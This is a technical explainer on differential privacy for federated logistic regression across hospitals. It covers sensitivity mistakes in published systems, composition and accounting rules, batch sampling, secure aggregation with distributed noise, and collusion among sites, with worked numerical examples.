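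In the first, each hospital carries out steps 2 to 5 for every local update to its own copy of the model, then sends the resulting coefficients to the server, which averages them. This protects individual records because every use of them includes clipping and noise. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* describes such a scheme, with five passes through the local data per round. That comes to about 940 noisy updates per round and 93,750 over 100 rounds. The privacy analysis has to count all of them, although the server sees only 100 uploads from each site.

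The second is the institution-level scheme from the heart disease study by Tertulino and colleagues. Each hospital trains without noise, clips the total change in its coefficients to length C, and adds noise once before sending the result. They point out that record-level protection would require clipping and adding noise inside the local training loop. The sensitivity is 2C if another dataset replaces the hospital's. With C = 1 and the same privacy budget, each of the five hospitals would need noise of 52.8 per coordinate, 2,000 times as much as before.

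Sending gradients is the simpler choice for logistic regression. The 2024 review also cites a comparison in which clipping gradients gave better models than clipping parameters.

### Noise that is too small

If the sensitivity is wrong, training still runs normally with no visible sign of the mistake, and the model is usually more accurate than it should be. The NIST guidelines (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) use the term "privacy hazards" for pitfalls like this, where a sound definition fails in practice.

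Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found an error in the noise calculation of published code for training a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The developers stated ε = 0.21. The researchers trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled image in the data and 100,000 without it, and the two groups differed so clearly that ε had to be above 2.79. The software averaged the loss over a batch before clipping, so each record's gradient was already divided by the batch size. The developers then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

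A hospital can easily make the same mistake, since standard software returns the gradient of the average loss. With 2,000 records, clipping each record's share of that average to length 1 lets through an original gradient of length 2,000. Tramèr and colleagues suggest checking that the gradient of a batch is never longer than the claimed sensitivity times the number of records. They knew of two earlier implementations with very similar errors.

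Another mistake is to read "Lap" in Jayaraman and colleagues' bound as independent Laplace noise on each coefficient. The bound applies to noise with scale b, added once to the finished coefficients. Its proof uses the Euclidean sensitivity and a noise density proportional to e^(−‖z‖/b), where ‖z‖ is the length of the whole noise vector. For one coefficient, this is the ordinary Laplace distribution. For 21 coefficients, the noise vector has an average length of 21b, while independent Laplace draws give a typical length of 6.5b.

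Noise drawn independently for each coordinate needs a scale set by the L1 norm, which can be √21 ≈ 4.6 times the Euclidean length. If the scale is set by the Euclidean length instead, a stated ε of 1 can actually be 4.6, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to 98.

Two later systems for federated logistic regression reuse the formula, applying it to each weight separately. One is the card fraud detector that Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020) describe in *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*. It has 28 weights, so this error alone can multiply ε by 5.3.

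In the fraud detector, each party also scales its noise to protect the average of all parties, but the paper relies on that noise to protect one honest party when all the others collude. With 100 parties, the noise is a hundredth of what that protection requires. Byrd and Polychroniadou report that the noise hardly affected accuracy even at ε = 0.0005. Against colluding parties, the two errors together could turn that value into about 0.26 per round, which would still be a respectable privacy guarantee. But the calculation assumes feature vectors of length at most 1, and the system uses unscaled transaction amounts. A payment of 500 can produce a gradient 500 times longer than the formula allows.

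As described, the protocol also draws the noise only once, in a set-up phase, so colluding parties could cancel it by comparing two rounds. This may be an error in the description, and the program may draw new noise each round.

The other system is *PrivacyFL*, a simulator by Mugunthan, Peraire-Bueno and Kagal (2020). Its clients take several local steps and add noise to the resulting coefficients without clipping. This can be valid if the loss includes an L2 penalty, every feature vector has length at most 1 and the steps are small. Two runs from the same starting point on neighbouring datasets then stay within 2/(nλ) of each other, because the penalty pulls them together, and the noise can be based on that distance. Mugunthan and colleagues cite the formula but describe no scaling that would make it apply. Without such conditions, a site has to derive the sensitivity from the training procedure.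 *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) does this by separating the change caused by different data from the change caused by different starting models.

*Federated Logistic Regression with Enhanced Privacy* (2025) uses unclipped coefficients more soundly. Each site solves a local problem with a known minimum curvature, and the sensitivity is 2 divided by the product of the number of records and that curvature. Every record has length 1, and the noise is Gaussian. The derivation is valid if each site reaches the minimum. However, the stated ε covers only one update, not the whole run. The experiments also first divide each feature by its maximum, which uses the private data unless that maximum is public.

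Clipping the finished coefficients doesn't by itself justify adding only a little noise. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2019) clip each site's coefficient vector to length C and give its sensitivity as 2C/n. They assume that the coefficients that minimise the average loss are the average of the coefficients that minimise each record's loss, which is true for a simple mean but not for logistic regression.

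If only one patient has a diagnosis code and there is no penalty, the coefficient for that code grows without limit, upwards if the patient had the complication and downwards if not. After clipping, the coefficient vector has length C and points almost entirely along that coordinate, in one direction or the other. Changing that patient's outcome therefore moves the vector by nearly 2C, which is about 2,000 times the stated sensitivity for a hospital with 2,000 records. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues includes a term that keeps each site's coefficients close to the last shared model. That term could support a valid curvature-based bound, but they do not use it in their sensitivity calculation.

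Some schemes base sensitivity on the gradients a site observes instead of the worst case. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* proposes using the length of the longest clipped gradient in the current batch, on the grounds that it reflects the actual data more accurately. But sensitivity also has to cover records that the site doesn't hold. If one unusual patient has a gradient of length 0.9 and nobody else exceeds 0.4, removing that patient more than halves the noise, so the amount of noise reveals that the patient was in the batch.

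Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine clip each gradient to limit the sum of its absolute values, and draw independent Laplace noise at the correct scale for that limit. However, their ε of 0.1 applies to one round, and training took 2,436 rounds.

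## How is the privacy budget counted over many rounds?

Every round uses part of the privacy budget, because the server can combine a hospital's updates to estimate its gradient more accurately than any single update allows. Late in training the coefficients barely change, so the hospital sends almost the same average gradient in every round, each time with new noise. Averaging 50 such updates reduces the noise by a factor of √50, about 7.

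Composition rules convert the privacy loss in each round into an ε and δ for the whole run. For the five hospitals, with 2,000 records each, 50 rounds and a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the crudest rule requires more than ten times as much noise as the exact one for the same protection.

The rules differ in how they treat the privacy loss. For an output y and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, this is

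Z = ln(P[A(D) = y] / P[A(D′) = y]),

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous noise. A loss of zero means that y fits both datasets equally well, and a large positive loss means that y is strong evidence for D. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that the losses of independent releases add up. Rounds of training aren't independent, because each model depends on earlier updates. The bounds still add up, since clipping limits one patient's influence at any coefficients the server might send.

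### The noise for five hospitals under four rules

Basic composition adds the parameters: T rounds that are each (ε₀, δ₀)-private are together (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-private. Each round then gets ε₀ = 0.02 and δ₀ = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing one record changes a hospital's average gradient by at most 0.001, so the classical Gaussian rule gives

σ = 0.001 × √(2 ln(1.25 / (2 × 10⁻⁷))) / 0.02 = 0.280.

Basic composition assumes the worst possible loss in every round, which almost never happens. Steinke gives the example of a series of counts with Laplace noise, where the total loss reaches its maximum only if every noise value falls on the same side. For 50 counts, the probability of this is 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion.

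Advanced composition ignores such rare events at the cost of a small extra δ′. In Steinke's version the total is

ε = Tε₀²/2 + ε₀ √(2T ln(1/δ′)), with δ = Tδ₀ + δ′.

If the hospitals reserve half of δ for δ′, each round has δ₀ = 10⁻⁷, and the equation becomes 25ε₀² + 34.9ε₀ = 1. The solution is ε₀ = 0.0281, and the classical rule then gives σ = 0.204. An older version of the equation gives σ = 0.208 because it bounds the average loss per round by ε₀(e^ε₀ − 1) instead of the tighter ε₀²/2. UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture 6* lists both bounds, the first from Dwork and Roth's textbook.

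Advanced composition helps only when each round has a small ε₀. For 50 rounds at ε₀ = 1, it gives a total ε of 59, which is worse than the simple sum of 50.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) avoids converting each round to an ε₀ and δ₀. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ).

This means that large losses are no more likely, in the sense of this average, than for a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. With Gaussian noise, Z has exactly that distribution in the worst case, with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the sensitivity. The values of ρ add up over rounds, and a simple formula converts the total:

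ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Solving for ρ gives

√ρ = √(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ) = 3.537 − 3.393 = 0.144,

so the whole run may use ρ = 0.0208. Each round gets a fiftieth of this, and

σ = Δ √(T/(2ρ)) = 0.001 × √(50/0.0416) = 0.0347.

Most of the improvement comes from allowing for rare large privacy losses only once. Advanced composition allows for them in each round, which multiplies the noise by √(2 ln(1.25/δ₀)) = 5.7, and then again for the total. Steinke points out the same redundancy in analyses of training on random batches.

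The simple conversion still wastes some noise. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure privacy by a single number μ. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal variable with variance 1 has mean 0 or μ. Gaussian noise gives μ = Δ/σ in one round, and over several rounds the squares add up:

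μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²) = √T Δ/σ.

Fifty rounds with noise σ therefore protect a patient exactly as well as one release with noise σ/√50. This is the noise left after the server averages the updates, so in the worst case no attack beats averaging. The exact condition from Balle and Wang allows μ = 0.268 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and

σ = Δ√T/μ = 0.001 × 7.07/0.268 = 0.0264.

| Accounting rule | σ at each hospital | Noise in the average of five |
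|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 0.280 | 0.125 |
| Advanced composition | 0.204 | 0.091 |
| zCDP, simple conversion | 0.0347 | 0.0155 |
| Exact Gaussian accounting | 0.0264 | 0.0118 |

In the earlier example, the gradient started at 0.14 for the intercept and 0.015 for a typical medical feature. With basic composition, the noise would be almost as large as the intercept's gradient and eight times as large as the medical feature's.

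The value of μ also describes the protection more precisely than ε does. For an attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate, μ = 0.268 limits the detection rate to 8.4%, compared with the 13.6% calculated earlier from ε = 1. Dong and colleagues consider μ up to 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline, and say that μ = 6 guarantees almost no privacy.

### How the noise grows with rounds and a tighter budget

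Since μ depends only on ε and δ, and Δ = 2C/n, the exact formula is

σ = 2C√T/(nμ).

Four times as many rounds need twice the noise, so 200 rounds would need σ = 0.0528. Twice as many records halve it. The dependence on ε is clearest from the zCDP formula. When ε is small compared with ln(1/δ), ρ is about ε²/(4 ln(1/δ)), which gives

σ ≈ Δ √(2T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Halving ε roughly doubles the noise. In the exact calculation, ε = 0.5 requires σ = 0.0497, 1.9 times the value for ε = 1.

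Jayaraman and colleagues use this approximation for logistic regression trained by several parties. For a single hospital in the example, it gives 0.0339, slightly less than the 0.0347 from the full zCDP conversion. This is still more noise than necessary at ε = 1, where 0.0264 is enough. But at a stated ε of 10, the approximation gives too little noise, and the exact ε is about 10.5.

Privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so early rounds use up ε faster than later ones. Jayaraman and colleagues show that the model after t of T rounds has a privacy loss of about √(t/T) ε, so a run that stops after 25 of its 50 planned rounds has used about 70% of ε. If a hospital chose its noise level for a single release at ε = 1 and then used that level in each of 50 rounds, the whole run would have an ε of 9.4.

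Hospitals can also divide the budget unevenly across rounds. In the example, any noise schedule is valid if the sum of (Δ/σ_t)² over all rounds stays below 0.0719, the square of 0.268. If the first 25 rounds use twice the standard noise, the last 25 can use σ = 0.0200 instead of 0.0264.

Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove that the same limit holds even if the hospitals choose each round's noise after seeing earlier results, as long as they stop before the sum exceeds the limit. This stopping rule is called a privacy filter. For other kinds of noise, *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) gives conditions under which a similar filter is valid.

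If a site takes five noisy local steps before each upload, the 50 rounds contain 250 noisy gradients, and each needs σ = 0.0590. Adding noise only to the finished upload doesn't avoid the need for more noise. Heikkilä (2024) notes in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* that the usual bound on the sum of the clipped gradients grows in proportion to the number of local steps.

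### What accounting software computes

For Gaussian noise on full-batch gradients, the formula above is enough. Random batches make the distribution of Z more complicated, and most accounting software is designed to handle that case.

Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017, bounds the privacy loss separately for each order α > 1:

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)ε_α).

For a fixed α, the values of ε_α add up over rounds. The software tracks this sum for many values of α and, at the end, reports the smallest ε that any of them gives for the chosen δ. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP exactly when ε_α ≤ αρ for every α. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 for neural networks, computes essentially the same quantities for noisy training on random batches.

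Numerical accountants calculate the whole distribution of the privacy loss for one round on a fine grid. They then combine T copies of it by convolution, the operation that gives the distribution of a sum of T dice. The result is exact up to a small rounding error that the software can bound.

The total privacy loss can't be calculated exactly from only an ε and δ for each round, because procedures with the same pair can have different total privacy losses over many rounds. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, improved on earlier composition bounds by treating privacy as a problem of statistical testing. But finding the smallest total ε for rounds with different parameters is computationally intractable in general, as Dong and colleagues note, citing a 2016 result by Murtagh and Vadhan. Their approximation uses the fact that, after many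 rounds with small losses, almost any procedure behaves like Gaussian noise with some μ. In their example, this works well after only ten rounds.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) lists TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and Opacus (for PyTorch) as open-source libraries for noisy gradient training. Numerical accounting is now the usual choice. Opacus uses it by default and also offers Rényi and Gaussian accounting. Google's accounting library for TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy supports both numerical and Rényi methods. For the five hospitals, a numerical accountant should return the same 0.0264 as the formula.

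### What a site gains from random batches

In many systems, each site computes its update from a random sample of its records. If nobody else knows which records are in the sample, a patient gains some protection from possibly being left out. Steinke proves that a procedure with privacy (ε₀, δ₀) on the sample has

ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ′ = pδ₀

on the full dataset, where p is the probability that a record is drawn. With p = 0.1, ε₀ = 1 becomes 0.16. For small ε₀, sampling multiplies the loss by about p.

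Sampling records in each round does little to reduce the noise needed for logistic regression. If a hospital with 2,000 records samples 200, one record can change the average gradient by 0.01 instead of 0.001. This tenfold increase in sensitivity roughly cancels the tenfold privacy gain from sampling, so the hospital needs about as much noise as if it used every record, and the batch gradient also varies from sample to sample. The main benefit of sampling is less computation per round, which matters for large neural networks, but a hospital can compute 2,000 logistic gradients almost instantly.

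When all sites use the same batch size, sampling reduces privacy loss less at small sites, and not at all at a site that needs all its records to fill a batch. With batches of 64, the sampling probability p is 0.032 at a hospital with 2,000 records and 0.32 at a clinic with 200. A step with ε₀ = 1 then adds about 0.05 to the privacy loss of the hospital's patients and 0.44 to that of the clinic's patients.

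Sampling must also treat records separately. In Steinke's counterexample, a procedure uses the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise uses none of it, which gives no meaningful privacy gain. The same is true when a hospital decides at random whether to join a round with all its records, and the server can see whether it joined.

Privacy accounting methods usually assume Poisson sampling, in which each record enters the batch independently with probability p. The resulting ε normally covers adding or removing one record. To cover replacing a record, the five hospitals must double ε and, as Steinke shows, multiply δ by 1 + e^ε, using the original ε.

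### When the code shuffles instead

Most training code doesn't use Poisson sampling. It shuffles the records, cuts the list into batches of equal size and uses each batch once before it shuffles again. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, found that developers commonly shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling, and that the actual privacy loss can be substantially higher. (DP-SGD is noisy gradient descent on random batches.)

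For example, suppose there are 100 batches and so little noise that an attacker can recognise a patient's contribution in any batch. With Poisson sampling at p = 0.01, the patient appears in none of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, and the attacker then learns nothing. With shuffling, the patient always appears in exactly one batch, so the attacker always succeeds. More noise narrows this gap. *Scalable DP-SGD* notes that Chua and colleagues found the large differences at small σ and analysed only a single pass through the data.

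Shuffling remains common because it is faster and fits existing code. *Scalable DP-SGD* reports no known case of training on massive datasets with Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes the same mismatch in state-of-the-art implementations, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) finds that shuffled batches are still preferred in many large systems. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling first because it reflects practice, but its worst-case limits also apply to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

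Hospitals that fit a logistic regression can avoid the problem by using every record in every round. If they use batches, they should check that the code draws them with the sampling method used in the privacy accounting. This shuffling of records within a site is also different from the trusted shuffler that mixes messages from several sites.

### Patients with records at several hospitals

Under a rule called parallel composition, a patient with a record at only one of the five hospitals has a guarantee of ε = 1 for the whole run, not 5. Replacing that record directly changes only that hospital's gradients. The other hospitals react only to the models they receive, which the server computes from noisy updates, so their responses are post-processing for this patient.

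Parallel composition requires the hospitals' records to belong to different people. If a patient has records at three hospitals, basic composition adds the three privacy losses, giving ε = 3 and δ = 3 × 10⁻⁵. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that adding up ε and δ isn't tight. Because the three hospitals draw their noise independently, exact accounting multiplies μ by √3, to 0.464, which gives ε = 1.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

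Three records at the same hospital are worse because they can all push the same average in the same direction, while the hospital adds noise only once per round. Dong and colleagues show that μ then triples to 0.804, which corresponds to ε = 3.4. Clipping each patient's combined contribution, as described earlier, prevents this. To do the same for records at different hospitals, the hospitals would first have to find out which patients they share, and matching patients can itself reveal sensitive information.

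If hospitals choose different budgets, the patient's total budget depends on which hospitals hold the patient's records. With exact accounting, the square of the total μ is the sum of the squares of those hospitals' μ values.

### Does hiding the intermediate models help?

The accounting so far assumes an attacker who sees every update, but someone who receives only the final model knows much less. With an L2 penalty, each step pulls the coefficients towards the minimum, so a record's effect on an early step fades, and the noise from later rounds helps hide what remains.

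One coefficient with a quadratic loss of curvature λ shows how much this helps. With step size η, each step multiplies the effect of everything that came before by c = 1 − ηλ. If a changed record shifts every gradient by Δ, it shifts the final coefficient by

ηΔ(1 + c + … + c^(T−1)) = ηΔ(1 − c^T)/(1 − c).

The noise in the final coefficient has variance

η²σ²(1 + c² + … + c^(2(T−1))) = η²σ²(1 − c^(2T))/(1 − c²).

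Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the noise gives

μ = (Δ/σ) √[(1 + c)/(1 − c) × (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T)].

The factor multiplying Δ/σ is √T for an attacker who sees every update, so it grows without limit, but it never exceeds √((1 + c)/(1 − c)) for someone who sees only the final model. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, c is 0.9 and the limit is √19, so the privacy loss from the final model is never more than that from 19 fully visible rounds. In the five-hospital example, ε would fall from 1 to about 0.59 for someone who sees only the final model, even without counting the noise from the other hospitals.

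With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.01, the 50 rounds count as 49, so the gain almost disappears. The gain becomes large only in runs of several hundred rounds, because the count cannot exceed 199 at this penalty.

Logistic loss isn't quadratic, but *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) proves a similar result. The privacy loss of the final model approaches a limit as training continues if the loss function is smooth and has at least some curvature in every direction. The L2 penalty provides that curvature.

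Altschuler and Talwar, in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), showed that convexity is enough for the privacy loss to stop growing if training keeps the coefficients within a bounded region. The growth stops after on the order of Dn/(Lη) rounds, where D is the diameter of the region, n is the number of records in the average, L is the maximum gradient length and η is the step size. With 10,000 records in total, D = 10, L = 1 and η = 1, that is about 100,000 rounds, so the result would not help the hospitals in 50 rounds.

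Neither result protects patients from the server. The effect of an early update fades from the model, but the server can keep a copy of the update. Lowy and Razaviyayn's definition covers every copy, so the loss it measures keeps growing with √T. The other hospitals also see each new model, so they don't qualify as outsiders either.

The hospitals can still state a guarantee of ε = 1 against the server and a smaller ε against people who receive only the finished model. The smaller ε no longer holds if the server publishes intermediate models or someone leaks them.

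*Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to federated training with several local steps. It has the same restriction, because a bound that stops growing can't cover an attacker who stores every noisy upload if each round adds the same amount of noise.

### Tuning and repeated runs

Hospitals usually train more than once. If they try ten step sizes in ten full runs with the noise above, the server receives the updates from every run, and μ grows by a factor of √10 to 0.848. The actual ε is then 3.6, even if the hospitals keep only the best model and report ε = 1 for it. To stay within ε = 1 across all ten runs, each hospital would need to use noise with σ = 0.0834 in every round.

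Choosing between private models uses less of the privacy budget when the rejected ones stay secret. In *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2019), Liu and Talwar showed that a procedure can try a random number of settings and release only the best result, with a total ε about three times that of one run. Papernot and Steinke tightened the analysis in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021). But in federated training the server also sees the rejected runs, so these guarantees protect patients only from outsiders.

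The comparison between models also uses patients' records. Suppose each hospital tests a model on 500 of its patients. Replacing one of them can change the accuracy by 0.002. If the hospital reports the accuracy with noise of two percentage points, the squared loss is (0.002/0.02)² = 0.01, about as much as seven rounds of training. If those 500 patients aren't in the training data, parallel composition applies and the report doesn't add to the training patients' loss. But the hospital then trains on fewer records and needs more noise.

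Logistic regression needs less tuning than a neural network. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the curvature of the penalised loss lies between λ and λ + 1/4. The hospitals can therefore set the step size to 1/(λ + 1/4) without looking at any records. They can choose λ and the number of rounds on public or simulated data, which uses none of the privacy budget.

Retraining also uses privacy budget. If the hospitals refit the model every year on mostly the same patients, four runs double μ and raise ε to just over 2 for anyone whose record was in all four. New patients start with no earlier privacy loss, so to enforce one limit for everyone, a hospital has to record which patients' records it used in each run.

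## Can cryptography let the sites add less noise?

In the five-hospital example, each hospital adds noise of σ = 0.0264 to its average gradient, because the server sees every update separately. Averaging the updates leaves noise of σ/√N = 0.0118. If one trusted party held all 10,000 records, replacing a record could change the average gradient by at most 2/10,000 = 0.0002, a fifth of the limit at a single hospital, so noise of σ/N = 0.0053 would give the same privacy.

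*Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise* (Imtiaz, Mohammadi and Sarwate, 2019) derives this gap in terms of variance. With N sites, the pooled noise has 1/N of the variance left after averaging separately protected updates, so its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of 2.2 for five sites and 10 for a hundred. The gap matters most for weak signals, such as the typical medical feature's starting gradient of 0.015, which is almost three times 0.0053.

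Cryptography can close most of this gap without a trusted party, by letting the server see only the sum of the updates.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of the sites' numbers and hides each number. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 12, 7 and 20. They calculate modulo 100, which means that they add or subtract 100 until a result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number in that range, called a mask: 58 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 76 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

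- A sends 12 + 58 + 31 = 101, which becomes 1.
- B sends 7 − 58 + 76 = 25.
- C sends 20 − 31 − 76 = −87, which becomes 13.

The server adds 1 + 25 + 13 and gets 39, the true total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing about A's number from A's message, because A's combined mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) presents the standard version of secure aggregation for mobile phones. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) uses pairwise masks for groups of up to a few dozen sites. Each pair of sites exchanges a secret key, and both use it to generate the same masks. In larger groups, each site splits its number into random-looking shares and sends them to several servers.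 The shares hide the number as long as at least one server doesn't collude with the rest.

Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) adapts it to cross-silo training.

### Dividing the noise among the sites

Masks alone provide no differential privacy, because the exact sum can still expose a patient. But they hide each site's update, so only the sum needs enough noise. The variances of independent noise terms add up, so each of N sites can add noise with variance σ²/N, as Heikkilä and colleagues explain. In the example, each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0118 instead of 0.0264. The noise in the sum of the five updates then has a standard deviation of 0.0264, and the noise in the average has 0.0053, the same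 as if a trusted party had added it. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings across sites, divides its noise in the same way.

Heikkilä and colleagues tested the idea with record-level privacy on a neural network that classifies photographs. Its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a network trained with a trusted server, and much higher than when each site protected its own updates, especially at ε below 2.

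The guarantee now depends on the cryptography as well as the noise. If an attacker stored the messages and later broke the key exchange, only each hospital's own noise of 0.0118 would protect its patients, which gives ε = 2.4 instead of 1. With 1,000 sites, each site's share of the noise would be so small that its patients would have almost no protection.

Imtiaz and colleagues use secure aggregation to prepare the noise instead of hiding the updates. Each site draws a noise value, the protocol reveals the sum of these values, and each site subtracts their mean from its own value, so the results add up to zero. In the example, each hospital would add one of these cancelling terms, of size 0.0236, and an independent term of size 0.0118. The combined noise in each hospital's message has the full size of 0.0264, but only 0.0053 remains in the average. However, the server sees both the individual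 messages and their average, and it can learn more from them together than it could if the noise were independent. By exact accounting, ε in the example is about 1.3.

### Why the protocols use whole numbers

A mask hides a number perfectly only if every possible value of the mask is equally likely. No such distribution exists over all real numbers, but one does over the whole numbers modulo a fixed number. Whole numbers also add exactly, while rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic could stop large masks from cancelling.

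Sites therefore multiply each coordinate by a large scale factor, round it to an integer, and undo the scaling after summing. With a scale factor of one million, a gradient coordinate of 0.14 becomes 140,000. The modulus must be larger than the range of possible sums, or the total wraps around to a wrong value. For the five hospitals, 24 bits per coordinate are enough, so one masked update of 21 coordinates takes 63 bytes.

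*Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) avoids this conversion by using real numbers that wrap around, like angles on a circle. In its cross-silo experiments, this method worked better than a whole-number protocol.

Rounding to whole numbers also complicates the privacy guarantee. Only the sum of the updates has enough noise to be private, and each hospital rounds its update before the protocol adds them, so the rounding cannot be treated as harmless post-processing of a private result. *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) adds that computers cannot represent normal noise exactly, and that the resulting errors can break the guarantee. Sites can avoid both problems by drawing noise that is already a whole number.

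The discrete Gaussian distribution gives each integer k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/(2σ²)). A single draw has the same Rényi privacy guarantee as continuous Gaussian noise. But the sum of several draws isn't exactly discrete Gaussian, and the difference can weaken privacy when many sites each add very little noise.

Skellam noise, the difference between two independent Poisson counts, doesn't have this problem. Adding Skellam values gives another Skellam value, and their variances add up, so N sites that each use variance V/N produce exactly the intended total V. Standard software can draw Poisson counts. The privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than for normal noise. At order α, Agarwal and colleagues prove

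ε_α ≤ αΔ²/(2V) + min{ [(2α − 1)Δ² + 6Δ₁]/(4V²), 3Δ₁/(2V) },

where Δ is the usual sensitivity and Δ₁ is the sensitivity measured by adding up absolute changes. The first term is the value for normal noise, and the second is the extra privacy loss. With a scale of one million, V for the five hospitals is 26,400², or about 700 million, and the extra loss is roughly a billionth of the first term. Rounding matters more, since it can increase the sensitivity by up to 1%.

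Agarwal and colleagues found that models trained with Skellam noise were as accurate on image and text tasks as models trained with normally distributed noise, if each coordinate had enough bits. Some of their models had a million coordinates or more, so each extra bit per coordinate added a lot of data to send. A logistic regression has far fewer coordinates, so it can easily use enough bits for either kind of noise.

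### Sites that subtract their own noise

Each hospital knows the noise it added and can subtract it from the sum. If two of the five hospitals give their noise values to the server, only the other three hospitals' noise protects patients, and ε rises from 1 to 1.3. If four collude, ε is 2.4 for patients at the fifth. A hospital that forgets to add its noise weakens everyone's protection in the same way.

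Sites can add more noise to allow for this. Heikkilä and colleagues set each site's variance to σ²/(N − T − 1) if up to T sites may collude. Even with T = 0, this is more than σ²/N, because each hospital that receives the average can subtract its own share. For the five hospitals, the rule gives:

| Colluding sites (T) | Noise each hospital adds | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0132 | 0.0059 |
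| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0068 |
| 2 | 0.0187 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0264 | 0.0118 |

Protecting against three colluders therefore removes the whole benefit. The loss is much smaller in large groups. With 1,000 sites, allowing for 100 colluders increases the noise by only about 5%.

*Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for federated logistic regression meant to keep colluders from knowing which noise to subtract. The protocol adds noise to each site's trained coefficients. Every site receives two encrypted noise terms from every other site and secretly chooses one from each pair. In a simulation with 5,000 clients, colluders who tried to subtract the noise did little better than those who subtracted nothing. A small group gets much less protection. Four colluding hospitals know both terms that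 each of them sent, so they have only 16 combinations to consider for each coefficient.

### Noise that no site knows

Jayaraman and colleagues solved the collusion problem in 2018 by generating the noise inside a secure multiparty computation, a protocol that lets several parties calculate any function of their private inputs and reveals only the result. In each round, the joint computation averages the sites' gradients, adds one noise vector that no site learns, and reveals the noisy average. Colluders cannot subtract noise they don't know, so one noise vector is enough for all the sites. A site's patients remain protected even if all other sites collude, provided that the protocol can withstand that many colluders.

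Their theorem gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a run of T rounds if the noise in the average has variance

σ² = 8G²T ln(1/δ) / (N²n²ε²),

where G is the maximum length of a gradient and n is the number of records at the smallest site. The proof starts from a sensitivity of 2G/(Nn) and uses zCDP with the approximation described earlier. For the five hospitals, it gives 0.0068, somewhat more than the exact 0.0053.

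The smallest site determines the noise because the method gives all sites equal weight. If one hospital had 400 records and the other four had 2,400 each, the formula would require five times as much noise as if the same 10,000 patients were split evenly. Weighting the hospitals by their number of records avoids this.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on KDDCup99, a dataset of network connections. The model used 122 features to predict whether a connection was part of a denial-of-service attack. They divided 50,000 training records among 1,000 parties, so each had 50, and set ε = 0.5, δ = 0.001 and T = 1,500. Within 200 rounds, accuracy on 20,000 test records was about 0.01 percentage points lower than for centralised training without noise. Methods in which each party protected its own gradient or model did worse by orders of magnitude.

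The size of the noise explains the difference. By the theorem, the noise in the average is 0.0115 per coordinate, and the noise vector has a typical length of 0.13. If each party protected its own gradient, the average would have √1,000 times as much noise, with a typical length of 4.0, while the average gradient is never longer than 1.

The experiment's δ looks too large, since it should be much smaller than 1/50,000 and is instead 50 times that. But the theorem overestimates the privacy loss by enough to make up for this. Exact accounting for the same noise gives ε = 0.47 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

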